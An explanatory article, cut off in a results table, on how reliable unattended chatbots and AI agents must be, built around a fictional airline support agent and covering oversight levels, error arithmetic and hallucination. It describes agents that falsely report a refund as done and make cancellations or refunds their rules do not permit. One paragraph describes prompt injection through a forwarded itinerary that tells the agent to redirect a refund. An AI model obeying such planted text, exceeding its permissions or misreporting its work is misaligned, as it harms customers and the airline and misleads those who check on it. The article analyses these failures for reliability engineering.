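# Chatbots and AI agents acting without human review: how reliable and accurate they need to be

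## What changes when nobody checks the output

A language model is a computer program, trained on a very large body of text, that produces text in reply to the text it receives. Its best-known use is the chatbot, which answers questions in ordinary language. Companies also connect language models to other software to make agents, which can send messages, buy things, and edit or delete data. Both can run unattended, meaning that no person reviews an answer or an action before it takes effect. How reliable such a system has to be depends on what it can do, how it fails, and whether anyone is in a position to notice.

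A fictional airline puts a support agent on its website. The agent answers questions about the airline's rules, changes bookings and pays refunds. It handles 10,000 requests a week, about one a minute around the clock. The airline's rulebook is the complete airline policy in *τ²-Bench* (2025), a set of tests for customer service agents. The airline setting comes from *τ-bench* (2024), whose developers based the rules on common sense and made them awkward on purpose, with limits on baggage, payment and changes that depend on the customer's membership tier and cabin class.

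*Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) lists fourteen tools for the same airline agent. Six only look things up, such as a flight's status or a customer's reservation. Another six change something. They book or cancel a reservation, alter its flights, passengers or bags, or send the customer a travel voucher. The remaining two are a calculator and a transfer to a human colleague.

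### How a language model comes to act

A language model only produces text. The scaffold, the ordinary software around the model, connects that text to the booking database. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers building on its Claude models, explains that the model writes a request, the developer's software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model.

Suppose a customer writes that she wants to cancel a trip. The scaffold sends the model her message, the airline's policy and a description of each tool, including its name and inputs. The model replies with a tool call, which is a short structured request that names one tool and fills in its inputs. Here, it names the reservation look-up and gives her reservation number. The scaffold runs the look-up, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back. The model then writes either another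 tool call, perhaps to cancel the trip, or a message to the customer. The cycle repeats until the model replies without a tool call or something else stops it, such as a length limit.

The model therefore receives only the text that the scaffold returns from the booking system, even when that text is ambiguous. The scaffold may run any well-formed call. The policy in *τ²-Bench* includes a warning that the booking software does not check whether a cancellation meets the airline's rules, so the agent must check before it makes the call. If the model misreads a rule, it can cancel a ticket that should not be cancelled, and nothing else will stop it. An airline could build the check into the software, and probably should for a rule as simple as "within 24 hours of booking".

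A person can step in between the tool call and its execution. Whoever builds the scaffold decides whether it waits there.

### Degrees of human involvement

With a human in the loop, the software running the agent holds each step until a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the agent acts without waiting for approval, but a person watches and can stop it. An unattended agent acts without approval or live supervision. Someone may read the logs the following week, but that is too late to stop an action such as sending a refund.

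The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance for companies from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, divides human oversight more finely, into four levels. At the strictest level, a person reviews and approves every action. At the second, the agent needs approval for significant steps, such as writing to a database or making a payment, and the person can take over at any time. At the third, it needs approval only after a failure or for critical steps, such as deleting a database or paying more than a preset amount. At the fourth, it needs no approval, though staff may audit its actions later.

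One system can operate at several of these settings at once. The airline might require a clerk's approval only for refunds above $500, so its agent would do nearly all of its work unattended. Dayos, a software company that IMDA presents as a case study, divides its internal IT tickets this way. It scored each type of ticket on how bad an error would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles 60% of tickets, such as password resets and access requests, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a selection of them afterwards. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the fault and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve. The agent does not work on the last 10%, which includes security changes. Dayos counts the first group as fully reversible, which seems generous for access requests, since a person may read material before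 their access is revoked.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, treats an agent's autonomy as a design decision separate from its capability. Developers can make a very capable agent consult its user before every step, or let an agent whose only tool is a calculator run all day unsupervised. If an approval step disappears after a model upgrade, that is because someone at the company removed it. The essay grades autonomy by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer.

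Human review is usually removed because there is too much output to check. If a clerk needed three minutes to check each of the airline's 10,000 weekly requests, checking them all would take 500 hours a week. That would occupy twelve or thirteen full-time staff, who could answer the customers themselves in that time. Monitoring the agent and stepping in only when needed takes less time, but IMDA points out that agents make decisions so fast that people have difficulty catching an unauthorised action before it causes harm.

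The customer can still catch some errors before the agent acts. Under the airline policy in *τ²-Bench*, the agent must list the details of any change to the booking database and get an explicit "yes" before making it. This is a good way to catch a wrong date or a misspelt name, but a poor check on much else. The customer approves the agent's description of the change and never sees the tool call, which may be different. The airline also can't count on customers to know its rules or to object to a refund they weren't due.

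### Assistance and automation

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes augmentation, in which a person reviews the output before it takes effect, from automation, in which the output is the final action. In the paper's example, an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable as an autonomous system.

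The reason is easy to put in numbers. The share of requests that end in an error for the customer is the model's error rate multiplied by the share of errors that the reviewer misses. Let the airline's model get one request in ten wrong. If it only drafts replies for a clerk, and the clerk misses one bad draft in five, then 2% of customers receive a wrong answer, or 200 a week. Take the clerk away and the share missed becomes one, so all 1,000 errors go out. The model is the same in both cases. (The one in five is an illustration; a tired clerk with a long queue may miss many more.)

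Human review probably affects which errors get through as well as how many. A clerk is more likely to stop a $4,000 refund on a $400 ticket than a baggage fee that is off by one bag, so the errors that survive review should tend to be smaller or more plausible. Without review, absurd errors like that refund go through too.

Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan write in *New Paper*, an essay on the same research for general readers, that tools with a human reviewer can be less reliable, which they call a reliability "discount". In some of these uses people do not even want consistency, since a writing assistant that produced the same story every time would be useless. For customer-facing bots, they call reliability "non-negotiable". That is fair as a principle, but it leaves open how much reliability is enough. A bot that only quotes baggage allowances plainly needs less of it than one that pays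 refunds.

### How an unattended agent fails

A false statement does harm when somebody believes it and acts on it, and until then the customer may still look the matter up or ask a member of staff. An action, however, takes effect as soon as the scaffold runs the tool call. This is why the division between tools that read and tools that write matters so much. If the airline gave its agent only the six look-up tools, the agent could misinform customers but could not damage a booking.

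The simplest failure is a false statement. Researchers call it a hallucination when a model presents a plausible falsehood as fact. For example, the airline lets a regular member flying economy check one bag for free. If the agent tells the customer "two", the customer packs two and pays $50 at the airport.

A related failure is citing a source that does not support the answer. For example, the agent writes that a ticket is refundable and links to the airline's refund page, but nothing on that page supports the claim. An answer is grounded when its cited sources support it, so even a correct answer can be ungrounded. An unsupportive link is also harmful because many readers will take it as proof without opening it.

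When an agent takes actions, the most obvious failure is taking the wrong one, such as moving a customer's flight to Thursday when she asked for Tuesday. The model may have chosen the wrong tool, or given the right tool the wrong input.

An action the agent has no permission to take may be exactly what the customer asked for. The airline allows a cancellation only if the customer booked within the last 24 hours, the airline cancelled the flight, the ticket is in business class, or the customer's insurance covers the reason. If a customer with an uninsured economy ticket bought a month ago changes his plans, the agent might cancel and refund it anyway. The software does not block the refund and the customer does not complain, so the airline may learn of the error only from its accounts. The same can happen with compensation. A silver member who complains of a cancelled flight can receive a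 certificate worth $100 per passenger, but only after the agent has confirmed the facts. An agent that skips this check can give away $500 on a booking for five.

Some actions cannot be undone. The first edition of the Singapore framework, which IMDA published in January 2026, gives as examples permanently deleting data, sending communications and making payments. A wrong or unauthorised action may also be irreversible, and the rules can make it so as easily as the technology can. At this airline, customers may add checked bags to a booking but may not remove them, so an agent that adds a bag by mistake cannot correct the error within the rules. Cancelling a seat on a full flight may also be impossible to reverse, since someone else may buy the seat within minutes.

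When an agent falsely reports that a task is done, it has misinformed the customer and also failed to take the action or taken a different one. For example, it writes "your refund is on its way" although the tool call failed or it never made one. Nothing ensures that this message matches the database. A Delta passenger described such a case in August 2026, according to View from the Wing's *Delta’s AI Told A Passenger Her Flight Home Was Safe* (2026). This failure is more worrying than it looks because the customer, who is often the only person who would have checked, no longer has a reason to.

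Another failure is prompt injection, in which someone places text in a page, email or file that the agent will read, to make it follow their instructions instead of the airline's. This can work because the model receives the airline's policy, the customer's words and the results of its tool calls as one body of text, and may follow instructions anywhere in it. A forwarded travel itinerary could contain a line telling the agent to cancel the booking and send the refund to another card. Some of the airline's rules limit the damage, such as the rule that refunds for cancelled flights go back to the original payment method. But the booking software would have to enforce such a rule, because the same attack could override one that exists only in the agent's instructions.

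Finally, an agent can fail to escalate, which means handing a case to a person when it should. The airline's agent must transfer a customer whose request falls outside the actions it can take, such as cancelling a trip she has already partly flown. If the agent tries to handle the request itself or turns her away, it has failed even if everything it wrote was true. Transferring everyone would send all 10,000 requests back to the staff. Some of those transfers would also be pointless, because under the policy even staff cannot change the number of passengers on a booking.

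### What "reliable" means

A success rate counts all these failures equally, so a misquoted baggage fee weighs as much as a cancelled flight home. It also does not show whether the failures are concentrated in one kind of request or scattered at random. If the agent always fails on bookings with several passengers, the airline can send those to its staff, but it cannot do this when the agent fails on a random one in twenty requests, even though the success rate may be the same.

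Rabanser and colleagues therefore treat reliability as something separate from average success. They take its dimensions from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures kill people, and break them down into twelve metrics. The four dimensions are these:

- Consistency: the same request under the same conditions gets the same outcome each time.
- Robustness: performance holds up when a customer words the request differently, a tool times out or a database returns its fields in another order.
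- Predictability: the system's stated confidence indicates when it is likely to fail, so that a person can take over those cases.
- Bounded severity: when the system does fail, the harm stays within limits that its operator can accept.

The paper calls the last of these "safety", in an intentionally narrow sense. The paper also doesn't cover deliberate attacks, so an agent could score well on all four dimensions and still cancel a booking because a forwarded itinerary contained an instruction to do so.

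Rabanser and colleagues partly agree that a high enough success rate would make the four dimensions unimportant. For high-stakes autonomous work, they say unpredictable failures would stop mattering at a success rate somewhere between 99.9% and 99.999%. For the airline, that means between ten failed requests a week and one every ten weeks.

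## The arithmetic of errors over many steps and many users

For 99.9% of whole requests to succeed, each step must succeed even more often. To cancel a trip, the airline's agent looks up the reservation, applies the cancellation rule, describes the change to the customer, makes the tool call and reports the result. If each step goes right 99% of the time, all five go right only about 95% of the time. At 10,000 such requests a week, about 490 would fail, while a 99.9% target allows only ten failures.

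### How errors compound

If a task requires n steps to succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability p, the whole task succeeds with probability p^n. At 99% per step, a 100-step task succeeds about 37% of the time (0.99^100). To complete the same task 99% of the time, the agent needs a success rate of about 99.99% per step (the hundredth root of 0.99). Dividing the acceptable failure rate for the whole task by the number of steps gives roughly the failure rate allowed at each step.

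| Success per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |
| 99.99% | 99.95% | 99.8% | 99% |

The formula treats every error as final, but agents can often repair a mistake. A look-up with a mistyped reservation number returns an error message, and the model can try again. If an agent that gets 99% of steps right repairs nine in ten of its errors before they do any harm, its rate of lasting errors falls from 1% to 0.1% per step, and its success rate over 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. So p^n underestimates the success rate of an agent that recovers well. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) at METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, read transcripts of failed runs and concluded that models had become much better at adapting to mistakes instead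 of repeating the action that had failed. Recovery helps little after a mistaken payment or deletion, though, because noticing the error doesn't reverse it.

Correlated errors also make the formula too pessimistic when p is an average over all steps. Suppose the model misreads the policy in one run out of a hundred and gets every step of that run wrong, while the other ninety-nine runs are perfect. Then 99% of steps succeed, and so do 99% of runs, because errors concentrated in one run cause fewer runs to fail than the same number of errors spread across many.

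The formula overestimates reliability when p comes from short, clean tests and one mistake in a long run makes the next more likely. In *Capable but Unreliable*, Wilson Lee (2026) looked for this effect in Toolathlon, a set of test tasks that take about 20 rounds of tool calls on average. Twenty-two models each attempted 108 tasks three times. Lee counted a tool as part of a task's usual path if more than half of the successful runs used it. After a call to a tool outside that path, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be outside it too. When a model succeeded at a task in some runs and failed in others, its successful and failed runs were similar in the first half and diverged only later.

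An unusual tool call is not necessarily a mistake, so the 22.7 points do not measure how much one error raises the chance of another. But they do suggest that errors are not independent. Wilson Lee also estimates that restarting the third of runs that had strayed furthest by the three-quarter point would raise the success rate of those runs by 8.8 points. The airline could safely restart a run only if the agent had not yet changed anything, because a second attempt might otherwise pay the same refund again.

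Errors can be correlated across customers as well as across steps. If the agent fails on a random 1% of requests, it makes about 100 errors a week, and between 80 and 120 in nearly every week. If it misreads a rule that applies only when a storm cancels flights, it may make no errors for months and then 3,000 in a weekend. The yearly total could be similar, but the airline's staff can fix 100 errors a week and probably can't fix 3,000 at once.

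### The half-life model

Counting steps is awkward, since the same task can be five large steps or fifty small ones. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, used the time a person would need for the task instead. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human work, given that it has not failed yet. This chance is the hazard rate. If it is constant, success halves with every additional stretch of a fixed length h, as the amount of a radioactive substance does:

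S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

Here t is the task's length in human working time and h is the agent's half-life. Doubling the task's length squares the probability of success.

An agent with a half-life of 10 hours succeeds at half of 10-hour tasks and a quarter of 20-hour tasks. For a half-life h, the longest task the agent can complete with success rate s is h × log₂(1/s). With a 10-hour half-life, that is about 3.2 hours for 80% success, 9 minutes for 99%, and 52 seconds for 99.9%. An agent that can do a day's work half the time may therefore be too unreliable to handle a short customer request alone. Each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the task length by ten. METR had found that the length of tasks agents can complete doubles every seven months. At that rate, Ord calculated, each additional nine would take about two more years to reach.

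METR measures much the same quantity without assuming a constant hazard. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the task length, measured by how long a human takes, at which a fitted curve predicts the agent will succeed half the time. The 80% horizon uses an 80% success rate instead. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The horizon measures task difficulty rather than the agent's working time, since the agent usually finishes much faster than a person.

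The published horizons are long but imprecise. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Timothy Lee, 2026) reports that METR put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. Under the half-life model, the 99% horizon would then be between 4 minutes and nearly an hour. Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reads METR's chart as showing an 80% horizon of about 4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, whereas a constant hazard would make them about three times shorter. At four to six times the 80% horizon, the 50% horizon of Mythos Preview would be 16 to 24 hours, but METR warns that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. METR's November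 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes the capabilities that matter for AI research as "getting harder to measure".

Part of the imprecision comes from the human completion times. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The time that horizons take to double changed by less than 10% in every variation. Forecasts of progress are therefore less sensitive to these errors than estimates of what an agent can do today.

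METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could spoil the result. Anyone who wants a figure has to extrapolate from a curve, and the answer depends heavily on which curve they choose.

### Does the hazard stay constant?

Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) dropped the assumption that the hazard is constant. Gus Hamilton had fitted METR's data with a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^b). This is the half-life model when b is 1, but the hazard falls as the task goes on if b is below 1. Hamilton's estimates of b were below 1 for every model and mostly near 0.6, compared with about 0.37 for people.

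If b is 0.6, an agent with a 50% horizon of 10 hours would have an 80% horizon of an hour and a half and a 99% horizon of about half a minute. The half-life model gives 3.2 hours and 9 minutes. Compared with that model, the Weibull predicts better performance on very long tasks and worse performance on short ones, which make up most of a support agent's work. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99% horizon twenty times as long. Ord calls such horizons "deeply uncertain", which seems right.

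Success rates on real work also fall more slowly with task length than a constant hazard would predict. In October 2026, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, agents succeeded on an estimated 46% of the company's research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Under a constant hazard, doubling the task length would square that rate, to 21%, but the estimate for tasks of four to eight hours was 35%.

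A curve can be flat because tasks differ in difficulty, even if the agent doesn't get safer as it works. Suppose half of all tasks are hard, and the agent has a half-life of 1 hour on them, while the other half are easy, with a half-life of 100 hours. Overall success is about 47% at 10 hours and 44% at 20 hours. The hazard seems to have almost vanished, although it is constant within every task, because nearly all the hard tasks have failed by the tenth hour and almost only easy ones are left. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

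The time a task takes a person is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) re-estimated METR's horizons for 26 models and found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. This may not hold for customer service, but if it does, an airline gains little safety by giving its agent the 5-minute requests and keeping the 20-minute ones for staff.

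### Repeated runs of the same task

Running each task once can't distinguish an agent that always fails on certain tasks from one that sometimes fails on every task. Two agents could both average 80% even if one solves the same 80% of tasks every time and never solves the rest, while the other has an 80% chance of solving any task on each try. If each agent tries every task eight times, the first succeeds on all eight tries for 80% of the tasks, and the second does so for about 17% (0.8^8).

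Pass^k is the share of tasks an agent solves in all k tries. The more familiar pass@k is the share it solves at least once in k tries, and it reverses the ranking of the two agents. Over eight tries, the steady agent still scores 80%, while the erratic one scores over 99.99%. Pass@k suits a programmer who can test several drafts and keep one that works. It does not suit a task like issuing an airline refund, where the first attempt takes effect.

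To estimate both scores, testers run each task n times, with n at least as large as k, and count the successes c. With C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b items from a, the estimates for one task are:

- pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)
- pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

If an agent succeeds in 8 of 10 runs of a task, for example, its pass^2 for that task is 28/45, or 62%, and its pass@2 is 98%. The agent's score is the average over all tasks.

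Real agents fall between the steady agent and the erratic one. METR found that an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of tasks that take 90 minutes to three hours, always failed at about a third, and gave mixed results on the rest. The two scores can be far apart. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) reports about 78% on pass@10 and 36% on pass^10 for one agent that operates a desktop computer.

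Both imaginary agents have a one-in-five chance of failing a customer who asks once. The airline should still prefer the steady one, because it can send the requests that agent fails on to staff. A successful test of the steady agent is also some evidence that it will handle the same request from the next customer, whereas the erratic agent may pass a test one day and fail it the next.

Repeated runs can also test whether the hazard rate stays constant during a task. If it does, two runs of a one-hour task carry the same risk as one run of a two-hour task of the same kind. The agent should therefore succeed in both runs of a one-hour task as often as it succeeds in one run of a two-hour task, even if some tasks are much harder than others. If it succeeds in both one-hour runs more often than that, the hazard rises during a task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) applied this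 comparison to METR's records of individual runs.

None of Zhao's main analyses showed a falling hazard. For the five strongest models in METR's older data, the comparison pointed to a rising hazard, as if errors accumulated. The newer data are less clear. Three of the five models for which Zhao could compare runs from separate batches showed the same pattern, but when Zhao compared all runs and kept only tasks with measured human times, none of ten models did. The method also assumes that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, which can't be confirmed from the data. Zhao notes that a rising hazard could just mean that difficulty for the agent grows faster than the time humans need.

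So Hamilton's curve fairly describes average success over a mixed set of tasks, but it isn't evidence about what happens within a single task. If failures come from a mix of easy and hard requests, the airline should sort them before the agent starts. If errors build up during a request, it should cut long requests short or check them midway.

### When a human check pays for itself

An agent that falls short of its target can still run if a person checks the requests where an error would be expensive. Let p now be the probability that the agent gets an action wrong, L the average loss from a wrong action, d the share of errors the reviewer catches and c the cost of one review. Without review, each action carries an expected loss of p × L. Review prevents a share d of that, so it pays when

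p × d × L > c

Suppose a clerk costs the airline $30 an hour and takes three minutes to check a refund, so c is $1.50. Suppose also that the agent gets 1% of refunds wrong and the clerk again catches four errors in five. (Experiments with reviewers have measured d.) If a wrong refund costs the airline its full amount, checking a $400 refund prevents an average loss of $3.20, which is more than the check costs, but checking a $100 refund prevents a loss of only 80 cents. Checking is therefore worthwhile for refunds above about $190.

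A rule that sends refunds above $500 to a clerk makes sense for an agent that errs about once in 270 refunds. If a better model gets only 0.1% of refunds wrong, the break-even point rises to $1,875. The threshold should therefore change whenever the error rate does, and a company that picks a round number and never changes it is probably checking too many refunds or too few.

Clerks also block some correct refunds. If a clerk blocks one correct refund in a hundred, and each mistake costs $20 in complaints and extra work, that adds about 20 cents to the cost of a review, on top of the cost of the delay.

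The formula's omissions are worse problems. L is usually the airline's loss, but a wrong cancellation may also strand a customer, whose losses never appear in the airline's accounts. An average also hides rare disasters, so a company that could not survive its worst case should not rely on an expected value. Reviewing refunds does not help customers whom the agent wrongly refuses, because no refund reaches the clerk. And when errors are correlated, catching one can save far more than the amount of that refund, since it may reveal a fault that would otherwise repeat a thousand times. That is a reason to check a random sample of small refunds even where, by the formula, checking each one is not worthwhile.

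### How much testing proves a low error rate

Any decision about review requires an estimate of the agent's failure rate, p, and showing that p is small takes many tests. If the tests are independent, the chance that the agent handles n requests without a failure is (1 − p)^n. This chance is 5% when p is about 3/n, so after n tests without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/n.

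Showing that the airline's agent fails no more than once in 1,000 requests takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, or two days of traffic. Showing that it fails no more than once in 100,000 takes about 300,000 trials, or thirty weeks, and if one of them fails, the total needed rises to about 474,000. Even a very good agent can fail this test by bad luck, since one that fails once in a million requests still has about a one-in-four chance of failing at least once in 300,000.

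The main obstacle to running 300,000 tests is checking whether each result was correct. Computers can run the tests much faster than customers can send requests, but a clerk who spent three minutes on each result would need 15,000 hours to check them all. An automatic check of the final database takes less work, but it misses false statements made to the customer. If the check catches only 80% of failures, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 3/n to 3.75/n.

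*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, published by Ricky Butler and George Finelli in 1993, described this limit for software that must almost never fail, such as aircraft controls. For a target of one failure in a billion hours, the 3/n rule requires three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine. Butler and Finelli also rejected running several separately written programs together and multiplying their failure rates. Multiplication is valid only if the programs fail independently, and proving that at such low rates takes as much testing as before. The same objection applies if an airline uses a second language model to check the first. If each fails once in 100 cases, both fail together once in 10,000 only if the second is no more likely to fail on the cases the first gets wrong.

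Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. For someone who starts with no other knowledge of a system, a run without failures implies roughly an even chance of another run of the same length. After 10,000 requests without a failure, for example, there is about a 50% chance that the next 10,000 will also pass without one. Other evidence, such as a simple design or a mathematical proof, can justify more confidence. A language model offers little of either, so the proof has to come from the ordinary software around it. For example, engineers can prove that a refund limit in the payment system holds for every input, but they can't prove that the agent will always follow a limit in its instructions.

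Some recent research tries to predict rare failures before they occur. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely a model was to produce a given harmful output for each test query, even when that probability was tiny. The highest of these probabilities rose in a regular pattern as the number of queries increased, so the researchers could extend the pattern to forecast risks for up to a thousand times more queries than they had tested. This method reduces the amount of testing needed, but testers must know in advance which behaviour to look for, and the test queries must resemble real ones.

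The 3/n rule also depends on that resemblance, because it bounds the failure rate only for requests drawn from the same mix as the tests. Suppose the agent passes 300,000 trials, but 1% of real requests are of a kind the tests never included, and it fails on one in fifty of those. Its overall failure rate is then at least 20 in 100,000, twenty times the rule's bound of 1 in 100,000. The rule also assumes that the trials are independent. If testers made their 300,000 requests by rewording 300 basic cases, they may have little more than 300 independent trials, which would give a bound of about 1%. Attackers are a harder problem, because they choose their messages to cause failures and no random sample represents them.

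Agents can do much worse on real work than on tests. Naam estimates from company data that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after raising the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks. In METR's tests, Mythos Preview reached 80% success on tasks of about 4 hours. Part of the difference arises because METR bases task length on the time taken by people who are new to a project, and an insider might finish the same work up to ten times faster. METR also says that its tasks are "cleaner" than real jobs, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and that agents did worse on messier ones.

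The airline can test the agent under more realistic conditions by having it draft a response to every live request while staff still make the decisions. Thirty weeks of this would include real customers and their confusions, but might not include Christmas or a major storm. The airline would have to start the count again if it adopted a new model version or rewrote its refund policy.

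## Why models state falsehoods, and when they should decline to answer

An agent that answered every question with "I don't know" would never state a falsehood, but it would be useless. The airline's agent has to answer some questions and decline others, and language models often guess when they should decline. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traced this guessing to the statistics of training and to how developers grade models. *Nature* published a revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, in April 2026.

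### Producing true text is as hard as recognising it

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text, and so assigns a probability to every possible text. In post-training, developers adjust the model to be more helpful and accurate. The argument starts with pretraining, under the generous assumption that the training text contains no errors.

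All the plausible texts a model might produce can be divided into valid texts, V, and errors, E. Consider a test that involves labeling texts as valid or not, where half are valid texts sampled in proportion to how often they occur in real writing, and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can be used to do this labeling by counting a text as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors.

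A model that does badly on the quiz must also produce errors. If it gives a false text a probability above the cut-off, it mislabels that text and will also sometimes write it. If it gives true texts too little probability, they fall below the cut-off. A well-calibrated model still produces low-probability texts about as often as real writing contains them, and because false texts vastly outnumber true ones, most of what it produces there is false. Kalai and colleagues proved that

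error rate ≥ 2 × (quiz error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here δ measures miscalibration as the difference between how often the model's own texts have probabilities above the cut-off and how often real texts do. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because a model with a large δ could predict better by rescaling those probabilities.

A birthday that never appears in the training text illustrates the formula. The best the model can do is give each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is below the cut-off of 1/364, so the model labels every date "not valid", which is correct for all the wrong dates and incorrect for the true one. The true date makes up half the quiz, so the quiz error rate is one half. With δ at zero, the formula gives an error rate of at least 363/364, just below the model's actual error rate of 364/365.

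Models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns. But a model can also fail where a pattern exists if its design is poorly suited to the task. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 each time. Language models process text in chunks of several letters, which makes individual letters hard to count.

### Facts that appear only once

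The number of facts that a training text mentions only once helps estimate how often a model will meet a question whose answer the text left out. Suppose the text mentions birthdays ten times: Einstein's four times, Marie Curie's three times, and those of three private people once each. Removing one mention of Einstein's or Curie's birthday would leave others in the text, but removing one of the three single mentions would remove that birthday entirely. So three of the ten mentions give a birthday that the other nine don't, and the chance that the next mention concerns somebody new is also about 30%. Alan Turing devised this estimate of the "missing mass", the total probability of everything that has not yet appeared in a sample.

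If people ask about birthdays in the same proportions as the training text mentions them, about 30% of questions will concern someone the text never covered. A model that answers those questions will nearly always be wrong. This holds even if the model perfectly remembers the three birthdays that appear only once, because they are used only to estimate how many others are missing.

Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) contained an earlier version of this result, without the questions and "I don't know" answers that the newer theorem includes. Where the facts follow no pattern, a pretrained model's error rate is at least the share of training facts that appear exactly once, minus δ and corrections for sample size. By the newer theorem's formula, these corrections come to about 12 percentage points for a million training examples and half a point for a billion.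 A toy sample of ten is far too small for the theorem to give a useful bound, though the intuition is the same.

Training text names most capital cities many times, so this floor on the error rate is near zero for them, and models rarely get them wrong. But actual error rates can be higher than the floor. Training text often repeats the titles of books and articles too, yet models have been notorious for inventing titles. Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks are worse than databases at storing them.

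These theorems apply to a calibrated model fresh from pretraining. They do not show that hallucination is inevitable, though people sometimes read them that way. A model that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors, and post-training can teach a model to decline when it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues accept that such a model would be poorly calibrated in their sense, since it would no longer imitate the training text. Finished products still guess, which therefore needs another explanation.

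### Why grading by accuracy favours guessing

Most tests of language models award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average and declining earns none, so guessing is better even with a 1% chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues examined ten evaluations from popular leaderboards and found that only one, WildBench, gave any credit for admitting uncertainty. Even on WildBench, "I don't know" may score below a fair answer that contains made-up facts.

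Scoring models only on accuracy can reward them for guessing when they should decline to answer. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, Kalai and colleagues found that OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% incorrectly. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and declined to answer the rest. Ranking the two by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers.

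"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that developers choose training data, designs and finished models by scores that reward guessing, and so end up with models that guess. Three of its four authors work or have worked at OpenAI, so they should know how a laboratory makes these choices. But they did not test the claim directly by training a model under one grading rule and then under another. The mathematics shows only that guessing maximises the score, and it is less certain how far this explains the behaviour of actual products.

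### The confidence an answer needs

The remedy is to charge for wrong answers. Let a right answer earn 1 point, a wrong one cost λ points and declining score 0. An answer with probability p of being right then earns p − λ(1 − p) on average. This is above zero when

p > λ/(1 + λ)

If wrong answers carry no penalty, the confidence threshold for answering is 0, and any guess that might be right raises the expected score. A penalty of 1 point sets the threshold at 50%, a penalty of 3 at 75%, and a penalty of 9 at 90%. Kalai and colleagues credit earlier work with the idea of penalising errors. They add the proposal to state the penalty in the question, so that a model can adjust to the stakes as a student does.

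Suppose a customer asks the airline's agent how many bags she can check for free. Transferring her to a clerk for three minutes again costs $1.50, and a wrong answer costs her $50 at the airport. Compared with a transfer, a right answer saves $1.50 and a wrong one loses $48.50, so λ is about 32, and the agent should answer only if it is more than 97% likely to be right. If a mistake cost $15, λ would be 9 and the threshold 90%. If she asks whether she can still cancel a $400 ticket, and a wrong answer would lose her the whole fare, the threshold is 99.6%. An agent that uses one threshold for every question will transfer customers too often when mistakes are minor and too rarely when they are expensive.

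### What models did when they knew the penalty

In February 2026 Kalai and colleagues put the SimpleQA questions to four leading models, first without mentioning the scoring and then with the scoring rule added to each question. They also tried a simple check in which the model answered each question twice, compared its answers, and declined if they disagreed.

The table gives results per 100 questions for runs in which the models were not told the scoring. The wrong answers are calculated from the published scores, as accuracy minus the score at a penalty of 1.

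| Model | Right | Wrong | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 71 | 28 | 61 | 9 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 49 | 44 | 42 | 14 |
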